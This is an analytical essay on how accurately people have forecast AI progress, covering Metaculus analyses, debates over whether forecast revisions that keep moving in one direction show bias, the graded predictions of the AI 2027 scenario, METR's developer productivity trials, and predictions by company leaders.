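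Unresolved questions can also make forecasters look more conservative than they were. As with the Olympiad question, a late event leaves its question open, so the first questions to resolve will mostly be those whose events came early. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021), the Metaculus analysis that Open Philanthropy mentioned, includes 41 questions about when something would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than predicted, but this selection effect makes them weaker evidence that forecasters were too conservative.

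To get round this, Dillon checked how many of all 41 questions the forecasters had expected to resolve by then. They had given 11 at least a 25% chance. The lowest probabilities consistent with Dillon's groupings add up to about six expected resolutions among those 11, and four had resolved. On this count the forecasters had expected slightly too much progress, though the sample is tiny and one of the unresolved questions arguably should have counted as a yes.

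Correlation weakens the evidence that forecasters overestimated progress, too. Dillon also examined 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a deadline. Forecasters expected about 17 of the developments to happen in time, and 11 did. If the questions were independent and the forecasts unbiased, the chance of 11 or fewer would be 2.5%. Dillon considered this weak evidence because a general slowdown in AI would have affected many of the questions at once.

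Selection can also favour overestimates, because people who expect little to happen seldom make predictions striking enough for anyone to collect. *2025 in AI predictions*, which scores a collection of public predictions about that year, finds that most of them overestimated progress.

### The exchange under Lifland's retrospective

In 2022 a commenter on Lifland's retrospective argued that, since all the forecasts had been wrong in the same direction, people should also expect human-level AI to arrive sooner than predicted. The commenter suggested relying less on detailed theories of AI, which kept turning out wrong, and more on how long difficult technical goals have usually taken. From a rough set of such cases, they estimated a median of about 35 years, which they would shorten because machine learning was moving quickly.

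Lifland replied that "these few data points" didn't justify a strong revision. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average AI question on Metaculus, but not enough to outweigh Dillon's analysis, which leaned the other way.

Lifland was right about the count, since the two misses shared a cause. But the evidence on the other side was weak too. Dillon's yes-or-no questions all ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days, so they have little bearing on a forecast spanning several decades. Their outcomes were also correlated.

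Lifland and the commenter disagreed less about the conclusion than this suggests, because Lifland had already revised several forecasts. Lifland's median date for transformative AI had moved from about 2060 to about 2050, and the chance that it would arrive by 2036 had risen from a little over 10% to about 20%. Lifland attributed the changes mainly to what the MATH result implied about language models, with a small allowance for having been too sceptical in general. The commenter wanted to give more weight to the direction of past errors.

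One of Lifland's revisions moved the median date for an AI winning Olympiad gold from 2047 to 2033, and AI reached that standard in 2025. The revision removed 14 years of a 22-year error, leaving eight, so a larger allowance for past errors would have been more accurate here. But this is again a question about language models and mathematics, so it adds less to the commenter's case than a success in some unrelated field would.

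### One shock or a lasting bias?

A natural objection to this counting is that a shared cause may still be operating. If results on ten benchmarks beat forecasts because companies spent more than anyone expected, and spending keeps exceeding expectations, results on the next ten will probably beat forecasts too, even though the first ten count as only one surprise.

The objection is correct, but a low effective number of surprises makes the size of the bias uncertain without making zero the best estimate. It also means the next errors will tend to be in the same direction, so a forecaster can't count on overestimates on some benchmarks to offset underestimates on others.

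Much depends on what kind of surprise it was. Forecasts of MATH scores made before Minerva were bound to stay too low for years, but somebody making a new forecast could start from Minerva's 50%, and so needed no correction for that jump. Someone who underestimates the yearly growth in spending will start from the right place and be too low again next year. (Whether the causes of past errors will continue is a separate question.)

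We need forecasts from several years to tell these cases apart. Suppose half the variation in errors comes from a shock that hits every benchmark in a given year, and half is specific to each benchmark. Ten benchmarks in one year would then measure the forecasters' bias to within about 8 points, while two benchmarks in each of five years would measure it to within about 4, provided the yearly shocks are independent.

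Misses count as separate surprises only if the forecasts are new each time. Hypermind's 2021 forecasts for MATH in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 all followed from one judgement, so the fact that all four were too low is much weaker evidence of bias than four misses on new forecasts would be. It would also help to ask forecasters about the causes of progress, such as spending. If their forecasts of scores become accurate when actual spending replaces expected spending, the bias was in their spending forecasts.

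The survey for the end of 2025 that Epoch AI examined provides some of this evidence. Its median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity problems, about 13 too low on OSWorld, 7 too high on SWE-bench Verified, and almost exactly right on FrontierMath. On average, the forecasts were between 6 and 7 points too low, which could easily happen by chance even if the errors were independent. These forecasters mostly expected advanced AI soon, and their forecasts show no clear sign of the large bias in the older ones.

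Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave median forecasts of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 for LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, years ahead of that forecast. This is only one benchmark, and GPT-5.2 may have been a new shock. But the panel made its forecast years after Minerva and GPT-4, so failure to foresee those models can't explain the underestimate.

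## Do repeated revisions in one direction show a bias?

The most important AI forecasts, such as dates for artificial general intelligence, can't be checked against outcomes yet, but people can look at how forecasters have revised them. Cotra and Lifland, for example, each moved a median date for transformative AI about ten years earlier. Some people think a pattern like this is evidence of bias. They argue that forecasters who keep moving their dates earlier should do so again now, without waiting for more news.

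### Expecting to change your mind

Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that an event will happen, and you are about to see some new evidence. Your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). It follows from basic probability. If H is the event and E is favourable evidence, then

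P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the average of the two probabilities you might move to. If the right side came to 70%, you would already have reason to say 70%.

In 2023, Joe Carlsmith, who has written about AI risk while working at Open Philanthropy, used the rule to argue that people should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will ever double.

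To see why, suppose your probability is 10%, and you think there is a chance q that it will reach 20% at some point. Suppose also that you record it when it first reaches 20% or, if it never does, when the question resolves. The number you record must average 10%, because choosing when to record it can't change the average. It will be at least 20% in a fraction q of cases and at least zero in the rest, so its average is at least 20% × q. That can't exceed 10%, so q can't exceed one half. By the same reasoning, the chance that your probability will ever grow x-fold is at most 1 in x.

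One doubling is therefore unremarkable. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the author raises the probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. A coherent forecaster at 15% could have given such a rise a chance of about one half. Five doublings, from 1% to 32%, would be much more suspicious, because the forecaster should have given them at most about a 3% chance at the start.

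### Carlsmith's case for moving now

Carlsmith noticed that many people became more worried about AI whenever a better model came out, even when they had expected one. The example concerns the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but the reasoning applies to any forecast.

Someone in 2023 might think it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. They guess that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which averages to 18%. But if they actually saw such a model, they would say 50%. Replacing the 20% with 50% raises the average to 42%. They can justify this change without any new event in the world, because they already expected the model and have only corrected their prediction of how they would react to it.

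Carlsmith made a mistake of this kind. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the AI does exist. Carlsmith realised that the real prospect of such AI would be much more alarming than an 8% chance suggests, and soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

The argument works only if your later reaction will be better informed than your current one. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith treats whether to trust the later reaction as a matter of judgement, and tends to trust it in the case of AI because the later self will have seen more. This seems right for capabilities, since using a new system tells you a lot about what it can do. It is less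 obvious when you are reacting mostly to a week of excited commentary.

### Yudkowsky's complaint

In May 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single model that could handle language, video games and robot control. Metaculus forecasters then brought forward their date for an early form of general AI, and Yudkowsky criticised them for being so surprised. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed in a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). Gato only combined components that researchers had published over the previous few years, so the forecasters should have changed their date sooner.

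A forecaster on the question gave a different account. They had doubted that anyone would bother to build one system that handled both language and games. Gato removed that doubt, and they moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026 on that news alone. If lack of interest in the combination really was the main obstacle, an eight-year jump was reasonable, and nobody could have justified all of it before Gato.

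Yudkowsky also made a more general complaint in a Facebook post. He described a slightly better reasoner as someone who changes their mind six years before others do and then spends their life "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". The better reasoner's own beliefs would follow a random walk, so nobody could predict which way they would move next.

### Lewis's reply

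Gregory Lewis, who quotes the post in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that the random walk is the wrong standard. The rule requires only that the average of your possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equal your current one. It allows many small moves in one direction as long as rare, large moves in the other direction balance them.

Lewis gives the example of a forecaster who, in January 2022, puts Emmanuel Macron's chance of winning the French presidential election at 60%. Good news for Macron would raise this to 63%, and bad news would lower it to 54%. For these to average 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad. So the forecaster should expect to raise the forecast but has no reason to raise it yet.

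A more lopsided case can produce a long run of rises. Suppose a forecast starts at 60% and, at each step, has a 90% chance of rising by 2 points and a 10% chance of falling by 18. The average change is zero, but the forecast has a 35% chance of rising ten times in a row, to 80%. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten straight rises would happen about once in 1,000 tries. Someone who saw only the ten rises could easily conclude that the forecaster had been slow to raise the forecast, even though each step had carried a 10% risk of a sharp fall.

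Deadlines automatically produce repeated revisions in one direction for as long as the event hasn't happened. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the correct probability that it will happen within ten years starts at about 65%. It then falls each year that the event doesn't happen, reaching 10% when one year remains.

| Years left | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
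| Probability | 65% | 57% | 47% | 34% | 19% | 0% |

In the first year, the probability has a 90% chance of falling to 61% and a 10% chance of rising to 100%, which again average 65%. A forecaster who saw the downward trend and cut the forecast straight to zero would be badly wrong, because the event happens in about two cases out of three.

Lewis is right about the mathematics, and Carlsmith accepts the same point. But the deadline effect lowers probabilities, so it can't explain why people keep raising their probability of advanced AI by a fixed date. Lewis's more general argument can explain some of these increases. If you think an event is more likely than not, you should usually expect the evidence to favour it, so a forecaster at 60% can expect to raise their estimate more often than they lower it. A forecaster at 10% should usually expect the reverse, so the argument doesn't defend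 those who gave early AI a low probability and then raised it year after year.

Carlsmith describes an exception. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign one mile ahead saying so. You will probably find no sign, and your chance of dying will then rise to 10%. This rise in a small probability is predictable, but it is only 2 points and couldn't take a coherent forecaster from 8% to 50%.

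There is also a selection effect, because we see only the history that happened and not those in which forecasts would have moved the other way. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example with two hypotheses that each start at 50%. On average, the evidence should raise the first hypothesis's probability to 60% if it is true and lower it to 40% if it is false. The forecaster expects no change overall, but someone who looks back after learning the truth will see a drift toward it. So if AI progress is fast, even ideal forecasters who began unsure would mostly have revised toward faster progress.

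Being ahead of the crowd doesn't show great skill either. Lewis imagines ten events that a well-calibrated crowd puts at 90%, while a bolder forecaster says 99%. Nine of them happen, and in those cases the crowd ends up moving toward the bold forecaster, who can look very impressive, especially if the one exception comes last. But the bold forecaster has the worse Brier score, a measure of the squared distance between probabilities and outcomes, at 0.196 against 0.180 for the crowd (lower is better). Similarly, people who have long expected AGI by 2027 may have been right all along, but the movement of other forecasts toward their date doesn't establish that.

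### Dates are harder to judge than probabilities

Most published timelines give a median date, and the averaging rule doesn't apply to medians. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 55% chance that AGI will arrive in 2050 and a 45% chance that it will arrive in 2030, and that research next year will settle which. The median today is 2050. Next year it will either stay there or fall to 2030, so any revision will be toward an earlier date even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

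The mean date, 2041 in this case, does obey the rule, but it has no equivalent of the doubling bound. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proved that for any series of revisions to an expected value, however erratic, there is some situation in which a rational person would be very likely to produce it. Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 100%, which limits how far they can coherently move, but dates have no fixed range. If a forecaster becomes one percentage point less confident that AGI will take an extra thousand years, the mean date moves ten years earlier.

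The passage of time pushes expected dates later. If AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is always ten years, so every year without it moves the expected date a year later. Repeated revisions toward earlier dates must therefore come from news or from rethinking. Asking the same people each year for the chance of AGI by a fixed date, such as 2035, would be more informative, since the doubling bound would then apply.

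As with the surveys of researchers, an aggregate date can move because different people are forecasting, so *a visualization of changing agi timelines* tracks individuals who have made at least two forecasts. Some of them have changed direction. The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later, and then Kokotajlo and colleagues moved them earlier again in 2026, which a simple habit of lagging behind does not easily explain.

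### Should a forecaster follow the trend to its end?

People who notice a steady drift in someone's views sometimes advise them to "just update all the way." The forum essay *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* explains when this is bad advice. For example, someone might believe that AI will cause a catastrophe unless somebody finds a way to make it safe, which could happen at any time. Their probability of catastrophe should rise slightly each month without a solution and fall a lot if a convincing one appears. Jumping to 100% would ignore the chance of finding one.

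In other cases the advice is good. If one specific obstacle made someone doubt that AI would advance, and somebody removes it, they should drop the doubt at once rather than gradually. The forecaster who brought their forecast forward by eight years after Gato did roughly this.

A commenter on the essay suggests that repeated revisions in one direction can also come from updating too much. Suppose several people tell you, one after another, that they have come to believe something, and you move a little each time. If they are all relying on the same evidence, you may be counting it repeatedly and may already have gone too far, in which case the right correction is to move back. This could happen to someone who shortened their AI timeline each time a colleague did, when all the colleagues had read the same METR results. To an observer, their revisions would look just like those of someone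 who was updating too slowly.

### Tests for slow updating

The most direct test takes all the events that a forecaster put at 60% and splits them into those whose probability had just risen and those whose probability had just fallen. About 60% should happen in both groups. If 75% of the first group happen and only 45% of the second, the forecaster's revisions have been too small. Lewis suggests a related test of whether a forecaster's first predictions on each question are well calibrated while later ones become increasingly underconfident. Both tests need many resolved questions.

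The other main test compares revisions with earlier revisions, and it can begin before outcomes arrive:

next revision = a + b × last revision + noise

For a forecaster who uses all available information, a and b should both be zero. If b is positive, the forecaster tends to follow one revision with another in the same direction. With b at 0.3, a revision of 10 points leads on average to a further 3, then 0.9, and so on, for a total of about 14. In principle, the forecaster should have revised by 14 points at the start. If b is negative, the forecaster tends to overreact and then partly reverse the revision.

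In economics, this test often shows that forecasters revise too slowly. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, applied it to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests.

The results for prediction platforms are quite different. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examines daily changes in the crowd's median on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On most of them, a rise one day tended to precede a fall the next, probably because a few new forecasts can move the median on a question with few participants. The busiest questions showed some momentum, with a day-to-day correlation of roughly 0.1, but this disappeared after two days, and the author admits having to "torture the data" to find it. This is reassuring about how the platform reacts to daily news, but it has little bearing on whether people take five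 years to absorb the implications of an AI trend.

Augenblick and Rabin developed a third test, which applies to probabilities. It compares a forecast's movement, which is the sum of its squared changes, with the fall in its uncertainty. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a rational forecaster, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. Too little movement suggests sluggishness, and too much suggests overreaction.

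In the earlier run from 60% to 80% in ten small steps, movement is 0.004 while uncertainty falls by 0.08, twenty times as much. The forecaster seems to update far too slowly, even though the example assumes rational updating. Over many such forecasts, the rare falls of 18 points would make up the difference. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single series of small moves, however one-sided, is not enough to reject rational updating.

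When they applied the test to 3,408 people forecasting geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, they found 20% more movement than there should have been, which means these forecasters changed their minds too much on average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) could explain why people update too slowly in other settings. In its experiment, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. If the same holds for AI, forecasters may overreact to each minor model release and underreact to a result like Minerva's.

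All of these tests need a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster who gave each new piece of evidence about 85% of its proper weight. With 100 complete question histories, the test based on successive revisions detected this underreaction only 14% of the time, and the movement test 63%. Both tests were nearly useless for detecting a forecaster who updated properly from the wrong starting probability. That limits their usefulness for AI forecasts, because many people may simply have started out expecting slow progress.

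Even rational forecasters can keep making errors in the same direction. In *Learning About the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) simulated rational forecasters of interest rates and economic growth who had to learn how the economy worked as they went. When the forecasters started with somewhat wrong beliefs about long-run behaviour, they erred in the same direction for decades. After 70 years of learning, their beliefs were still far from the truth.

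For somebody deciding whether to adjust, it matters little whether such forecasters are irrational, since their forecasts are off either way. But the right correction is hard to know in advance. Farmer and colleagues cite work by other economists in which past revisions had seemed to predict errors, yet adding them to a forecasting model made its new predictions worse. This can happen when errors change direction. The US Congressional Budget Office's growth forecasts were repeatedly too low in the 1990s and repeatedly too high after the 2008 recession, so a correction based on the 1990s errors would have made the later ones larger.

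### How much the revisions are worth

If you think there is a 30% chance that a forecaster is sluggish, and that a sluggish forecaster is twice as likely as a sound one to produce a long run of revisions to earlier dates, then seeing such a run should raise your estimate to about 46%. Both inputs are invented, but a ratio much higher than two is hard to defend, because sound forecasters would also have moved their dates earlier if AI progress was fast. An increase of this size is a reason to check the forecaster's reasoning, but it doesn't justify taking another five years off the date.

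Carlsmith's exercise is more useful because it doesn't depend on the run of past revisions. Forecasters can write down what they expect to see next year and what they would then believe, and revise their forecast now if the average of those beliefs differs from it.

We need resolved questions to show that people revise their AI forecasts too little. On the tournament's question about MATH, for example, the superforecasters raised their forecasts after Minerva, but not by enough.

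## Which forecasts made since 2023 proved too high?

Since ChatGPT came out, many people have expected too much of AI. They include the AI Futures Project, academics who predicted how much AI would help programmers, and several heads of AI companies.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. The scenario describes, month by month, how a fictional company, OpenBrain, might automate its programming by early 2027 and build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) by the end of that year. It gives many figures for specific dates, so people can compare them with what happened.

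Two of the scenario's forecasts were for benchmark scores in mid-2025. It predicted that agents would rise from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems. Lifland and Kokotajlo give the best result by mid-2025 as 74.5%, which is 10.5 points below the forecast. The scenario also predicted a rise from 38% to 65% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer chores.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports smaller misses. It counts results for which the AI tried each software problem many times in parallel and a scoring program picked the best attempt. Counted this way, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had already reached about 80% by August. A commenter replied that such runs might cost more than paying a person, and that even these scores had grown by about 2 points a month instead of the predicted 3. On OSWorld, an agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% on 3 October, about a month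 later than forecast. However, it took a corrected version of the test, on which some models score higher than on the original and others lower.

### How the pace multiplier works

To combine such results, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate a pace multiplier for each prediction by dividing the observed speed of progress by the predicted speed. A value of 1 means progress is as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

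Rough calculations of the multiplier vary widely with the assumptions and method. If "August" means the end of August, the scenario allowed about five months to reach the OSWorld score. AI took six, so the multiplier is 5/6, or about 0.83. For SWE-bench Verified, comparing gains instead of times gives 0.19, because the scenario predicted a gain of 13 points and AI gained 2.5. The commenter's figures of 2 and 3 points a month give 0.67 for the same prediction.

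In February 2026, using evidence up to the end of 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. That figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. When every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. They preferred to group the predictions by subject and average the groups, which gives 58 to 66%. They argue that computing power shouldn't dominate the grade because the main uncertainty is how capable AI will be for a given amount of it. This seems reasonable. If the seven computing predictions averaged exactly 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% to bring the overall mean down to 75%.

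The choice makes a big difference to the dates. In the scenario, the final rush to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication. At 84% of the predicted pace that would take 25 months and begin in May 2027. At 58%, it would take 36 months and begin in April 2028. (At 65%, Lifland and Kokotajlo got late 2027, which they moved to mid-2028 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly.)

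### What ran ahead and what fell behind

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The 80% time horizon rose at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the group's published graph. The graph contained an error, but the lower figure is the right one for grading the forecast that readers saw.

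The scenario also estimated AI research uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of improving AI software. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought uplift at the end of 2025 was only about what they had originally assumed for the start of that year. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its original estimate predated METR's trial of programmers' productivity, and that uplift had risen significantly during 2025. So the starting level was too high. A pace multiplier mixes that error with a different one, expecting too fast a rise.

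In August 2026, the AI Futures Project revised the overall figure to roughly 70 to 90%. The group had also removed the mid-2025 benchmark and late-2025 computing predictions from the list, so the revision doesn't by itself show that AI sped up. The biggest remaining error was about how prominent an issue AI would be for the public. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened. The early-2026 chapter on coding automation, by contrast, had held up well.

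### Why a scenario is an imperfect test

The AI 2027 scenario describes one possible future, and it was faster than its authors' median forecasts. One of them said so in the comments under *Checking in on AI-2027*, adding that the scenario was close to what most of them considered the single most likely timing. Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers was 2030, compared with early 2027 in the scenario. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast behind the scenario, expected such an AI to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

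Other commenters pointed out that a story can be too fast even if every step in it is the most likely one. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking three. If every step takes its most likely time, the story lasts ten months. But the average total is 18 months, and the chance that all ten steps take one month is only 0.6%. Even an unbiased forecaster who wrote this story should expect events to move at about 56% of its pace. The actual scenario did not use the most likely event every time, because it was also meant to be plausible as a whole, so this effect can explain only part of the shortfall.

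It explains even less of the misses in 2025, because the SWE-bench figure was an explicit forecast for a few months ahead, with few intermediate steps where delays could build up. But as another commenter noted, even a firm sceptic about the scenario would probably not have expected much less progress by mid-2025. The early grades are therefore weak evidence about who is right about 2027.

### METR's productivity trial

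The clearest overestimate since 2023 came from a randomised trial of 16 programmers, which METR reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers worked on large, mature software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed real tasks from these projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

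Becker and colleagues also asked 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economists to predict the result. They received a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for a close guess. The table applies each group's answer to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Who | Expected time with AI | Measured time | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, beforehand | 76 minutes | 119 minutes | −43 |
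| Machine-learning experts | 62 minutes | 119 minutes | −57 |
| Economists | 61 minutes | 119 minutes | −58 |
| Programmers, looking back | 80 minutes | 119 minutes | −39 |

AI made the work 19% slower, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, every group was much too optimistic. The programmers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, as their predicted times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. They misjudged the effect of AI specifically, and still did so after using it for dozens of hours.

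Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, the projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, so the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Finally, their optimism may have led them to use it when it didn't help. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could still save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

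In all these forecasts, people overestimated how useful AI's existing abilities were in a demanding job. The forecasts concerned tools that already existed, so they aren't evidence that anyone expected AI to improve too quickly.

### The later estimates

METR began a second study in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut completion times by 18% for the ten who had taken part in the first study, and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero.

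METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some programmers and tasks were missing from the study. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave programmers less reason to join.

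Suppose, for example, that 100 tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 50% on the other 30. The true saving is 18.5%, but if programmers keep those 30 tasks out of the study, the measured saving will be only 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for this. The unadjusted speedup across both groups is about 6%. Using values deliberately chosen to favour AI raises it to 20%, which the paper doesn't present as a best guess. If the true figure was near 20%, the programmers' original forecast was about right for AI about half a year later, but the experts' forecasts were still too high.

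People's impressions have since become even more favourable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff, who know about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. The other respondents may well be overestimating again, though they were different people and were estimating something broader than time saved.

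Some evidence suggests that the leading companies are now seeing large gains. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates how much this raises a researcher's total output. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. If AI writes wordier code and speeds up important code less than trivial code, the figure falls to about 2. Kwa's own estimate is roughly 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

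Research also needs computing power, so Kwa converts the 2.8 into an overall speed-up of about 1.8. The AI 2027 scenario predicted a speed-up of 1.9 by the end of 2026. If Kwa is right, that prediction may come true nearly on time, although in February it was among those furthest behind schedule. Anthropic's own assessment in April 2026 was lower, well short of a doubling.

### What company leaders promised

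Company leaders' predictions are harder to grade, because the leaders rarely say what would count as success. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI agents might that year "join the workforce and materially change the output of companies." Intelligibberish's blog post *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives this partial credit. Agents were clearly doing software work in 2025. By September, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was bringing in over $500 million a year. There is much less evidence that agents changed the output of companies in general. But Altman said only that this *may* happen, so his claim is almost impossible to prove wrong.

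In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) marks this as failed, which is surely right for the software industry as a whole. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code made about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. AI's total share was higher, since people use other tools too, but nothing suggests that it was near 90%.

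Anthropic itself came closer to the forecast. Kwa estimates that AI was writing most of the company's code by the end of 2025, and by July 2026 people there wrote very little by hand. So the forecast was too early by a few months to a year at Anthropic, one of the most enthusiastic users of AI, and by more elsewhere. The exact error can't be calculated because Amodei didn't specify whose code to count.

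Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual person by the end of 2025. That didn't happen on any ordinary reading, since the best model then succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people about five hours. Intelligibberish also discusses Musk's October 2025 estimate of a 10% chance that xAI's next model, Grok 5, would achieve AGI. The model missed its planned release in early 2026, but a single case can't show that the 10% estimate was wrong.

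Some famous claims aren't due yet. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is unlikely to come true, but gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all. The deadline for Amodei's warning about the loss of half of entry-level jobs hasn't passed either. GPT-5, however, came out on time, in the summer of 2025, as Altman had said it would.

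### Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Its best-known prediction still has a year to run, as do the claims that depend on it, including the forecast of a secret US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Most of the essay's predictions that were checkable by mid-2026 had held up well. Computing power and algorithms had improved at about the predicted rate, investment had exceeded the forecast, and AI was performing strongly on tests of professional work. Revenue was lower than in the essay's scenario, which had an annual rate of about $100 billion, while the highest estimate for March 2026 was around $60 billion.

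The clearest failure was Aschenbrenner's claim that open-weight models, which anyone can download, would fade as leading companies kept their methods secret. He underestimated how fast open-weight models would advance. In mid-2026 the best of them were only about three to six months behind the leading companies' models. A narrower reading of his claim, that the very best models would stay proprietary, has held up.

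### Sorting the State of AI Report's misses

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. It has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The reports from 2023 to 2025 account for 12 hits, nine partial hits and nine misses. The table sorts those nine misses, with wording slightly shortened from the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

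| Year | Prediction | Direction of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Self-improving agents far outdo the best results in a complex environment | Too high |
| 2023 | A group spends over $1 billion to train one model | Too high |
| 2023 | Financial institutions launch debt funds for AI chips | Too high |
| 2024 | Investment in humanoid robots trails off | Too low |
| 2024 | Apple's research builds momentum for AI on personal devices | Too high |
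| 2024 | A game based on generative AI becomes a breakout success | Too high |
| 2025 | A major retailer gets over 5% of online sales through AI agents, and spending on AI-agent advertising hits $5 billion | Too high |
| 2025 | An AI-generated game is the year's most-watched title on Twitch | Too high |
| 2025 | "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign-policy doctrine | Neither |

Seven of the nine forecasts overestimated how much would happen and how soon. Only the first is mainly about what AI can do, while the others concern money, products and customers.

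The count also depends heavily on how the report words its predictions. Nearly all of them say that something *will* happen, so a miss is nearly always an overestimate, while an underestimate counts as a hit. In 2022, for example, the report predicted that investors would put more than $100 million into AI alignment organisations. This counted as a hit because Anthropic raised up to $4 billion, 40 times the threshold. The only prediction that missed by being too low was about humanoid robots, and it was one of the few that forecast a decline.

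Lenient grading also hides some overestimates. A 2023 prediction that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of a major American or Spotify chart was marked correct partly because such a song had reached number 27 in Germany.

*2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* called the ten predictions from 2025 aggressive and cited an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro that about three would come true. Two did, and five more were partly right. Because the predictions are meant to be bold, a low score doesn't show much bias in either direction.

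### What the overestimates have in common

Amodei and Musk both predicted too much too soon, and company leaders benefit when investors and customers expect a lot from AI. These incentives may explain why leaders make such claims in public, but not why so many other people find them believable. The economists in METR's trial made the largest error of all, though they were mostly academics and students with nothing to sell.

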